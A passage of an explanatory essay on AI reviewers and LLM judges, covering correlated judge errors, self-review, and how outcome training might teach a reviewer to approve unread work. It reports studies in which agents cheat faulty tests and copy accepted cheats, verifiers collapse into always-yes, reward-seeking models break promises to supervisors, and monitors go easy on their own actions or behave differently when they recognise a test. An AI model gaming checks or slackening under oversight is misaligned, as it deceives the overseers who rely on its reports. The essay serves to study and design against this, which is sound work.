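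The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member. The majority of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9% of them. On two other sets of sentences, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

Kohli calls this herding, but the judges couldn't have copied one another, because each prompt contained only the two sentences and the question. The models have probably learned similar mistakes from similar data. Asking them to reason step by step slightly reduced the effective votes, to 1.94. Choosing judges from different developers also helped little, because each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies.

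People did better, with between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes in a panel of ten. That comparison favours people, though, because the correct answer was defined as what most annotators had said, so a human majority could hardly be wrong. The low figure for the models doesn't depend on this definition, since they had only 1.99 effective votes on another test, where the correct answers didn't come from a vote.

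In the hierarchy from the first worked example, a correlation of 0.39 between the two reviewers' errors on bad items would raise the share of bad items that pass from 9% to 17%.

A more expensive second reviewer may not catch the first one's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with two cheap models that return only a probability for each permitted answer. When one of the cheap models, Jev, was wrong and most confident, 96% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer. If their errors had been independent, about 50% would have matched. The researchers collected all the verdicts separately, so the language models were not deferring to Jev.

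They then calculated what would happen if Jev decided the easy cases and passed the uncertain ones to a language model. Even with the best possible threshold for passing cases on, the combination beat the strongest single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. But it saved a lot of money, because the language models cost at least 16 times as much to run.

Asking one model several times is an even weaker form of second review. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports that errors in repeated verdicts from the same model had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for one family of models and 0.66 to 0.71 for another. Calculations that assumed independent votes were typically off by 8 or 9 percentage points, and allowing for the correlation cut the error to less than one point.

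Yang and colleagues also let pairs of judges see and rebut each other's verdicts. A weak judge paired with a strong one, GLM-5.1, improved by 24 percentage points and reached 89.7% accuracy. But GLM-5.1 alone was right 90.0% of the time, so the pair did no better than its stronger member. The weaker judge may have deferred to GLM-5.1, which would be sensible but would make its review redundant. Yang and colleagues are cautious about the gain because their software counted unreadable first answers as votes for one of the options and didn't record how often this happened.

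AI agents that review their own work, as some engineers in the CodeRabbit survey have them do, can be too strict. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) reports an experiment in which a capable model answered 100 olympiad mathematics problems and various reviewers could reject its answers and have them revised. A mid-tier reviewer from another model family raised accuracy by 12 percentage points without making any correct answer wrong. When the model reviewed its own work, it rejected answers 2.1 times as often as that reviewer did but repaired a third as many. It rejected 35% of its own correct answers, and accuracy didn't improve significantly.

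Self-review isn't always so harsh. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, cite work by Khullar and colleagues in which AI monitors went easier on actions that the conversation presented as their own. A model may therefore be too harsh when reviewing its own mathematics but too lenient when monitoring its own behaviour. An organisation would have to measure both kinds of error to find out which way its own reviewer errs.

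### Cheats that the record shows as accepted

If AI agents can read the record of what reviewers have accepted, the share of bad items may depend on earlier verdicts, contrary to the standard models of review. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents that wrote computer programs. One of the tests for each program was faulty, so correct code failed it. Agents could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. For example, they could write code that produced the answer the faulty test required.

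When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. The rate rose to 94% among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, and fell to 4% among those who saw only honest work. So a single false approval can greatly increase the number of bad items that reach the next reviewer.

Vaid tested whether the approval itself mattered by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. Agents copied it far more often when the record marked it as accepted than when the record marked it as rejected or gave no label. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added one line to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Agents still often copied the cheat after that, so approval isn't the whole explanation. They also learned a working method from the cheat, in a task where every honest solution failed.

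Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code. It was strict, approving only one cheat out of 172. Yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, also cheated. Hiding rejected work might have prevented some of this. When an honest teammate warned agents about the cheat, only 20% of them cheated if the record hadn't labelled it, but 82% did if the record marked it as accepted.

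Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But none of the 3,055 agents working on a second problem cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the imaginary auditors. These results are weak evidence that Anthropic's models resist their peers in other settings, because Hu and colleagues (2026), as Vaid notes, found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

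These agents were producing work, which is different from approving a colleague's cheat as a reviewer. The experiments are still relevant because agents treated an earlier approval as a reason to break a rule stated clearly in their instructions. An AI reviewer that can see past approvals could do the same.

### Noticing a bad teammate without fixing the problem

Reviewers are useful only if somebody acts on what they find. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026), teams of four AI agents cooked soup in a video game while talking in a shared chat. In most games, one agent had secret instructions to misbehave while sounding cooperative. It might promise to do one job but do another, take over its teammates' jobs, or put ingredients where they would slow everyone down.

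Across 720 games, somebody on the team named the bad teammate in 88% to 97% of games, depending on the type of misbehaviour. But a team recovered only if a single message both named the teammate and described what had gone wrong. Teams sent such messages in 61% of games with the agent that broke its promises, and they recovered some of their performance. They sent them in only 31% of games with the agent that misplaced ingredients, and showed no clear recovery.

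The bad agent's behaviour could not change, so its teammates could recover only by working around it. That makes recovery harder than in ordinary review, where a reviewer can reject the item. But flagged errors often survive in ordinary review too. *Detection Without Correction*, which the olympiad paper cites, found that when AI systems revised an answer after a reviewer flagged an error, the revision was wrong 53% to 94% of the time. The repair rate, R, can therefore be low even when the detection rate is high.

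Heo and colleagues also told some teams to watch more actively for whoever was causing trouble. This helped against the agent that misplaced ingredients, but it made teams with no bad member serve 37.5% less soup. The experiment doesn't show whether agents leave the monitoring to one another, because no agent ever had sole responsibility for it.

### The experiment that is missing

The most direct way to test whether AI reviewers lower their standards would be to give them all the same items and instructions, but tell only some of them that another reviewer will check each item later. No such experiment appears to have been published, so it isn't known whether language models approve more readily or look less carefully just because they expect another review.

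Shehata and Li's condition with one auditor comes closest to testing whether a model lowers its standards when it knows that someone else will check. They told the model that somebody would check its answer but didn't give that auditor's opinion. Average accuracy changed by at most 4 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and text. This is mildly reassuring, but the models were solving problems, not reviewing someone else's solutions. Most of them also got nearly every answer right, and a model that finds the problems that easy could put in less effort without making more mistakes.

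The exception was GPT-5.4 on the Multi-Challenge texts, where it fell from 98% to 25% when the prompt announced a single auditor. It adopted the wrong number in only 7% of these trials, so copying doesn't explain the drop. GPT-5.4 may have left the work to the auditor. It may also have misunderstood the task, since these texts were conversations with users and the extra instructions could have distracted it from the question about the log. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on about half of the same texts with no auditor, which makes a misunderstanding more plausible.

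One of Vaid's experiments also varied what agents knew about a later check. Of 68 agents who worked alone and were told in their instructions that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 cheated. Of 68 agents who worked in teams with an empty record and were not told this, 4 cheated. But the first group learned how to get past the check, while in the missing experiment agents would learn only that a check exists.

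Mazaheri and Mazaheri show that an AI reviewer's place in a process can change its cut-off for reporting a mistake. They asked three models to look for mistakes in mathematical solutions that were in fact correct. The models raised fewer false alarms when they had already checked a different solution and gone through a repair step than when they had been through an unrelated exchange of the same length. The reduction ranged from 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points and occurred with all three models and all five wordings of the instructions.

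The models became more willing to approve solutions, but Mazaheri and Mazaheri found no sign that they got better at telling good solutions from bad ones. In the terms used for human reviewers, p1 and p2 both rose. This may have been an improvement, because the models had been raising too many false alarms. It also differs from relying on a later reviewer, because the repair had already happened and concerned another item. On one model, a strongly worded instruction to be lenient had less effect than the earlier repair. So experiencing a process may change a reviewer's standard more than reading a sentence that describes it.

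A test for free-riding must attach a cost to effort. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) offers a suitable design, the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game, in which an agent can pay for information that mainly helps the next agent on its team. The game separately records whether the first agent obtains the information, whether it passes it on, and whether the next agent uses it. A version for reviewers would let each reviewer pay to examine an item that a colleague might also examine.

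The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. If a lone reviewer approves 30% of bad items, researchers would need about 1,400 bad items in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 35%, far fewer than the 22,500 trials Shehata and Li ran. Effort is also easier to observe than on a hospital ward, because researchers can count how many files an AI reviewer opens, how many tests it runs and how much it writes before giving a verdict.

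The instructions should say how the verdicts combine. As in the Danish picture experiment, a version in which one approval is enough would help separate strategic reasoning from relaxing because others are also reviewing. Some instructions should also describe the later reviewer as careless, to test whether an AI reviewer lowers its standard even when it has been told not to trust the later check.

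## Whether training on outcomes could teach an AI to rubber-stamp

A prompt can tell an AI reviewer that somebody else will check an item, but training may affect its behaviour more, because training reinforces whatever has worked before. A developer who rewards a whole chain of reviewers for its final decisions could unintentionally teach one of them to approve everything. The argument has four premises:

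1. The developer rewards the reviewer whenever the chain's final decision is right, whoever made it right.
2. Later reviewers repair many of the flaws that this reviewer misses.
3. Checking has a cost, because a reviewer who looks for flaws also refuses some good items.
4. Training makes behaviour that earns more reward more common.

If all four conditions hold, the reviewer may learn to approve without checking. This also requires that stopping the flaws only this reviewer would catch be worth less than approving the good items it would wrongly refuse.

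### How training assigns credit

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The score doesn't show which parts of an attempt were good. In one common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model attempts the same task several times and training compares each score with the group's average.

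If an attempt has many steps or involves several models, training also has to divide the credit among them, which is known as the credit assignment problem. Outcome training solves it crudely by giving every step the same reward. Suppose the first reviewer approves a flawed item without reading it and the second catches the flaw. The final decision is right, so training reinforces both the first reviewer's approval and the second reviewer's catch.

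One undeserved reward does little harm, because training in effect averages over thousands of items. It favours approving items without reading them only if the chain of reviewers is right more often when the first reviewer does that than when it checks.

### A worked example

Suppose 10% of items are flawed. A reviewer that checks the items catches 90% of the flaws but wrongly refuses 5% of the good items, and its refusals are final. Later reviewers repair a share R of the flaws that reach them and pass every good item. The reviewer gets one point if the final decision is right and nothing if it is wrong.

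In 100 items, checking catches 9 flaws and refuses 4.5 good items. Catching a flaw changes the result only if the later reviewers would have missed it. So checking changes the expected reward per item by

0.09(1 − R) − 0.045.

This is positive when R is below 0.5 and negative when R is above it.

| Share of missed flaws that later review repairs (R) | Right decisions if the reviewer checks | Right decisions if it approves everything |
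|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.5% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.8 | 95.3% | 98% |

The analyst in Ye's model works less carefully because careful work takes effort. The reviewer here saves no effort by skipping the check, but false rejections alone are enough to leave it worse off when it checks.

When R is 0.8, approving everything is also best for the organisation, since the reward is the chain's accuracy. The first reviewer is useless but does no harm. If the organisation then replaces the later reviewers with cheaper ones and R drops to 0.2, the model will still approve everything, because that was the right choice throughout its training. The chain's accuracy falls from 98% to 92%, whereas it would have been 94.7% with a first reviewer that still checked.

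The threshold is 0.5 only if both kinds of error are treated as equally bad. If passing a flawed item is ten times as bad as refusing a good one, checking is worthwhile until R reaches 0.95. In much of the work that gets a second review, such as giving medicines to children, passing a flawed item is the much worse error. But the higher threshold applies only if the developer builds that difference into the reward, and a simple score for right and wrong decisions leaves it out.

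The result also depends on refusals being final. If somebody re-examines refused items and restores a share A of the good ones, checking changes the reward by 0.09(1 − R) − 0.045(1 − A). When A equals the repair rate R, checking raises the reward whenever R is below 100%.

### Two reviewers with the same reward

Two reviewers of the kind just described won't both end up signing everything, although the argument seems to predict that every reviewer in a chain will. The chain is right 90% of the time if neither checks, 94.5% if one does, and 91.1% if both do and their errors are independent, because together they refuse nearly a tenth of the good items. Each reviewer therefore gets more reward by signing if the other checks, and by checking if the other signs. When both sign everything, R is zero, so further training should bring checking back.

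Two separately trained reviewers would probably divide the work, with one checking and the other signing without checking. Copies of a single model can't do this if they can't tell which position they hold. Their best strategy is for each to check 57% of items at random. Both copies then sign about 18% of items without reading them, and the chain is right 92.6% of the time. Telling each copy whether it is first or second would let them divide the work.

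As with human reviewers, mutual rubber-stamping needs a further cause, such as a penalty for effort. Developers may penalise long answers or slow work to save computing time. In this example, a penalty of 0.05 points per check outweighs the benefit of checking even when the other reviewer doesn't check, so both sign without checking.

Outdated experience could have the same effect. Suppose one team trains the first reviewer alongside a second that still checks. The first learns to sign without checking, and the chain's accuracy rises from 91.1% to 94.5%. Another team trains the second reviewer alongside the old version of the first and gets the same improvement. When the organisation puts the two new versions together, neither checks, and accuracy falls to 90%, below the original 91.1%. Training the two together would restore checking, but only if at least one of them still checks sometimes,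 because training can't reinforce behaviour that never occurs.

Noisy credit can also mislead training. At an R of 0.4, checking is still better, but by only 0.9 percentage points. It would take about 3,500 attempts of each kind for checking to have a 95% chance of showing the higher average. Noise doesn't favour either behaviour in the long run, but in a short training run, a lucky streak for signing could make it the habit. This is less likely in large runs. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection's model Beam made over 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks of reinforcement learning.

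### Flaws that nobody discovers

A reviewer working alone can also learn to rubber-stamp if the developer rarely finds out about its mistakes. Suppose an AI reviews software changes by itself, and its developer counts an approval as wrong only if a user later reports a fault. If users report a share v of the faults that get through, checking changes the recorded reward by

0.09v − 0.045,

so the reviewer slackens when v is below 0.5.

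The formula is the same as before, with v in place of 1 − R, but the consequences are worse because an undiscovered flaw can still do damage, unlike a repaired one. If v is 0.3, a reviewer that signs everything appears to be right 97% of the time, and one that checks appears to be right 95.2% of the time. They are actually right 90% and 94.5% of the time, so training selects the worse reviewer. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites related theoretical work by Moya and colleagues, who give conditions under which training against a fixed but imperfect verifier raises reward while correctness falls.

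The two problems can also combine to favor signing without checking. In a chain, the gain from checking is 0.09v(1 − R) − 0.045, where R is the share of missed flaws that later reviewers repair and v is the share of the rest that users report. If R is 30% and v is 60%, the gain is negative, though it would be positive if only one of the problems were present.

This assumes that the developer learns about every false rejection. A programmer whose good change gets refused will probably complain, so the assumption is reasonable for software. In some other work, nobody finds out what happened to a refused item. Training then doesn't penalize false rejections, and the reviewer could earn a perfect record by refusing everything. Outcome training is therefore most likely to produce rubber-stamping where refusals cause immediate complaints and missed flaws stay hidden.

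### Lazy agents in teams of language models

Researchers who train cooperating AI systems on a shared reward have long had trouble with "lazy agents", which contribute little to the team. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists this kind of free-riding among five recurring failures in teams of language models.

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a system called ReMA, in which two agents take turns. One plans how to solve a mathematics problem and monitors progress, and the other carries out the reasoning. Both are the same model with different instructions, and every turn receives the same credit for the final answer.

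To see how much each agent contributed, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one message at a time and measured how much its next output changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but the reasoning agent had much less afterwards. It often summarised or copied the planner's text, and sometimes produced blank output.

Zhang and colleagues trace much of this to the way the training method divides the learning signal from each attempt by its number of turns. If two attempts earn the same reward, but one takes two turns and the other six, each turn in the shorter attempt gets three times the weight. Attempts with a lazy agent tended to be shorter early in training, so the method reinforced them more strongly, which had much the same effect as penalizing effort, although nobody had intended that.

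Removing it reduced the laziness but didn't eliminate it. Zhang and colleagues also gave each step credit for its influence on the next one, and rewarded the reasoning agent for discarding its earlier output and starting again when that helped. Agents trained with the full method solved 78.4% of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500, compared with 74.4% for agents trained with ordinary ReMA and 75.0% for untrained agents.

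The drop from 75.0% to 74.4% is a difference of three problems, so it isn't evidence that laziness made the team worse. The loss of influence is better evidence, and it suggests that training on a shared reward can leave one agent nearly idle. But the idle agent was copying a partner that had already written something, whereas the reviewer in the worked example relies on a partner that will act later. Giving reviewers a bonus for influence would also be risky, because they could earn it by objecting to good items.

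### Verifiers that learn to say yes

Models that grade their own work provide stronger evidence that training can produce a rubber stamp. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a Cohere language model to follow detailed instructions, such as length limits or bans on certain words. A verifier checked each answer against a list of requirements, and the reward depended on how many it judged the answer to have met.

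When the same model wrote and verified the answers, its score on IFEval, an instruction-following test that a simple program can mark, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 training steps. Dash and colleagues attribute the drop to "always-yes collapse", in which the verifier approves nearly every answer on every requirement.

They give two causes. First, the model is likely to be overconfident about the kinds of answers it tends to write. Second, because the same model writes and verifies the answers, training can raise the reward either by improving the answers or by making the verifier more lenient, and nothing in the training favors improving the answers.

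Another of their experiments helps separate these causes. They used the original model as the verifier and kept it fixed during training. After 200 steps, the writer's score was 73.8%, almost unchanged. So training with a verifier that had the same blind spots didn't improve the writer, but the score didn't collapse. The large fall seems to require a verifier that changes along with the writer, although the two runs differed in length. The survey of multi-agent training describes a similar problem when the verifier merely comes from the same family as the model being trained. Both models drift together until the verifier's reward carries no information.

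This collapse doesn't depend on later reviewers. The reward was the verifier's own approval, so no other check could catch a flaw it missed, which corresponds to v being zero in the worked example. The result confirms that training can make a reviewer approve almost everything, but not that frequent repair by others would be enough to cause this.

Rewards can also teach reviewers to reject correct work. *Honesty Is a Race* reports that models trained to review code call correct programs faulty when the payoffs are lopsided enough. It also cites an experiment in which Cheng and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for correct true-or-false verdicts to train it to resist agreeing with users. The share of true statements that the model called false rose from 38.5% to 51.5%.

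### How reliance on others spreads during training

Nobody appears to have trained an AI reviewer on the final decisions of a chain of reviewers while varying how often later reviewers correct the AI's mistakes. The closest experiment concerns earlier opinions. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small language model on arithmetic questions with four possible answers. Each question came with a hint that another person had suggested one of the answers. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct.

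The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The researchers then tested the models on 512 questions with wrong hints. Models whose hints had been right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. In the other runs, and in a run without hints, the wrong hints had almost no effect.

The questions had four options, so models whose hints were right 25% of the time had nothing to gain by copying them. Copying a hint that is right half the time helps if the model's own arithmetic is right less often than that. It may well have been, because the model was small and had to answer with a single letter, without writing out its working. If so, copying was sensible during training and became harmful only when the hints changed. A reviewer that had learned to rely on strong later review would fail in the same way when that review weakened.

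Soubki and colleagues describe such changes with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads through a population. Let s be 1 if the reviewer signs an item unread and 0 if it checks, and let ω be the chance of a given attempt after a training update divided by its chance before. The change in the average of s is

Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs].

The first term is the covariance between the trait and the boost from training. The second term, the change in how an attempt scores on the trait, is zero here because training the model doesn't change whether a given attempt signed without reading. Signing without reading therefore becomes more common if training raises the probability of such attempts on average, even though the reward is not defined in terms of it.

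In the worked example with R at 0.8, if each update makes attempts with a right final decision 10% more likely relative to the rest, a reviewer that signs half its items unread would raise that share by only about 0.06 percentage points after one update. Going from 10% unread to 90% would take about 1,800 updates. Training could therefore make a reviewer slacken so gradually that two successive versions look the same. Soubki and colleagues point out that the equation describes changes that have happened but doesn't forecast them, so this projection depends on the boost and the repair rate staying constant.

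Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which aims to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. If a reviewer has begun approving work without reading it, this could help show whether the cause is that later reviewers often fix what it misses or that training penalizes long answers. The remedy depends on the cause, since a developer can remove a length penalty without changing the later reviewers.

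A capable model might also reach the same behaviour by reasoning about how its developer scores it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on what they believe their grader rewards. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each version on invented documents. Some documents described company leaders who prefer honesty and a grader that rewards finishing the task, and others reversed these preferences.

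The copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Copies of a late version broke the promise 87% of the time if they believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if they believed it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the change came from believing that the grader rewarded honesty.

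A reviewer like this would adjust its checking to whatever it believed the grader looks at. If it thought that only the chain's final decision counted and that later reviewers were reliable, it could start approving work without reading it, and wouldn't need thousands of rewards to learn to do so. The evidence that training generally produces such models is mixed, though. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result on the open model Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. Olmo's training differs from o3's, so both results may be right.

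*Physics of RL*, a post that presents a toy mathematical model, suggests that the diversity of training tasks could matter. In the model, reward-seeking is more likely to win out when tasks are more diverse, because a habit that suits one task is less useful on others, while working out what earns reward helps on all of them. With enough diversity, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first. This is a hypothesis about training in general. If it holds, a reviewer that sees only one kind of file may be less likely to develop reward-seeking.

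### Rewarding the reviewer's own verdict

Not every improvement in credit assignment would help. Some methods that Zhang and colleagues cite from earlier research on cooperating agents use a counterfactual baseline, which compares the team's reward with what it would have been if one agent had acted differently. For a reviewer, that would mean comparing the final decision after its verdict with the decision after an automatic approval. The reviewer would then get no credit for results it didn't affect. But the average difference is the same as before, 0.09(1 − R) − 0.045, so training still favours signing when R is above 0.5.

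To keep the reviewer checking, the developer has to reward it for the accuracy of its own verdict, whatever the chain finally decides. In the example, a reviewer that checks judges 94.5% of items correctly, while one that approves everything judges 90% correctly. Repairs later in the chain don't affect this difference.

| What the developer rewards | Gain from checking if R = 0 | Gain if R = 0.5 | Gain if R = 0.8 |
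|---|---|---|---|
| The chain's final decision | 4.5 points | 0 | −2.7 points |
| The verdict's effect on the final decision | 4.5 points | 0 | −2.7 points |
| The reviewer's own verdict | 4.5 points | 4.5 points | 4.5 points |
| Its own verdict, with planted flaws in half the items | 42.5 points | 42.5 points | 42.5 points |

Planted flaws have known answers, like the stored images used in airport screening, so undiscovered flaws no longer distort the reward. Approving everything is now right only half the time, so about five attempts with checking and five without are enough to give checking a 95% chance of earning a higher reward.

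Individual credit can make the chain less accurate, however. When R is 0.8 and refusals are final, a reviewer that checks lowers the chain's accuracy from 98% to 95.3%. If both kinds of error are equally bad, this loss is worth accepting only if the repair rate will average less than 0.5 over the system's lifetime. An organisation that expects later review to stay strong would do better to have somebody re-examine the refusals, so that checking no longer causes it to lose good items.

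Half the training items should still be good, or the reviewer may learn to refuse everything. Rosu and Wang ran into a version of this problem at Anthropic (*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) when they trained an AI auditor to investigate other models, some with hidden instructions to behave in a particular way. Two simple rewards failed because the auditor learned to make up alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established.

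Results improved when a judge compared two investigations of the same model and half of the training included models with nothing hidden. The auditor, a small model called Haiku 4.5, then scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the larger Opus 4.6, and its score for avoiding false alarms stayed above 99%. It also did well on other models whose hidden behaviour came from further training instead of instructions, which suggests that it had learned more than how to spot one kind of planted flaw.

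Training an AI reviewer on equal numbers of good and flawed items can make it too suspicious when only a tenth of real items are flawed. The developer can correct for this by counting an error on a good item nine times as heavily as an error on a flawed one. With this weighting, approving everything still scores worse than checking, and the reviewer learns to judge doubtful items by how common flaws are in real work.

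Dash and colleagues combined several remedies for their self-verifying model. They rewarded it for matching known labels, penalised it for approving requirements on answers that had failed overall, gave it practice on its own recent answers, and took eight votes on each requirement instead of three. Together these raised the IFEval score to 77.0%. But the runs lasted only 100 steps, while the model without these remedies collapsed over 400, so the results don't show that the remedies would keep working over longer training. Training with a separate, stronger verifier brought the score to 85.0%.

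For some work, a developer can avoid relying on a language model's judgment. The survey of multi-agent training describes CriticLean, which trains a critic against a program that checks formal mathematics. The critic can't make that program more lenient, so their standards won't fall together. Most reviewing has no such program, because no rule can settle whether a loan is sound or a report is misleading.

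Planted flaws work less well on a reviewer that seeks reward, since it may check carefully only when an item looks like a test. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognise that they are in an experiment and behave as they think the evaluator wants. The planted items therefore have to look like real ones, as they do in tests of airport officers.

A developer who can't obtain enough known answers could instead vary the later review during training. Suppose the later review repairs 80% of missed flaws in half the training runs and is switched off in the others, and the first reviewer can't tell which runs are which. The average repair rate is then 40%, so checking earns more reward than signing without checking, even when only the final decision is rewarded. The advantage is just 0.9 points per item, however, and a reviewer that found a way to tell the two situations apart would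 soon check only when the later review was off.
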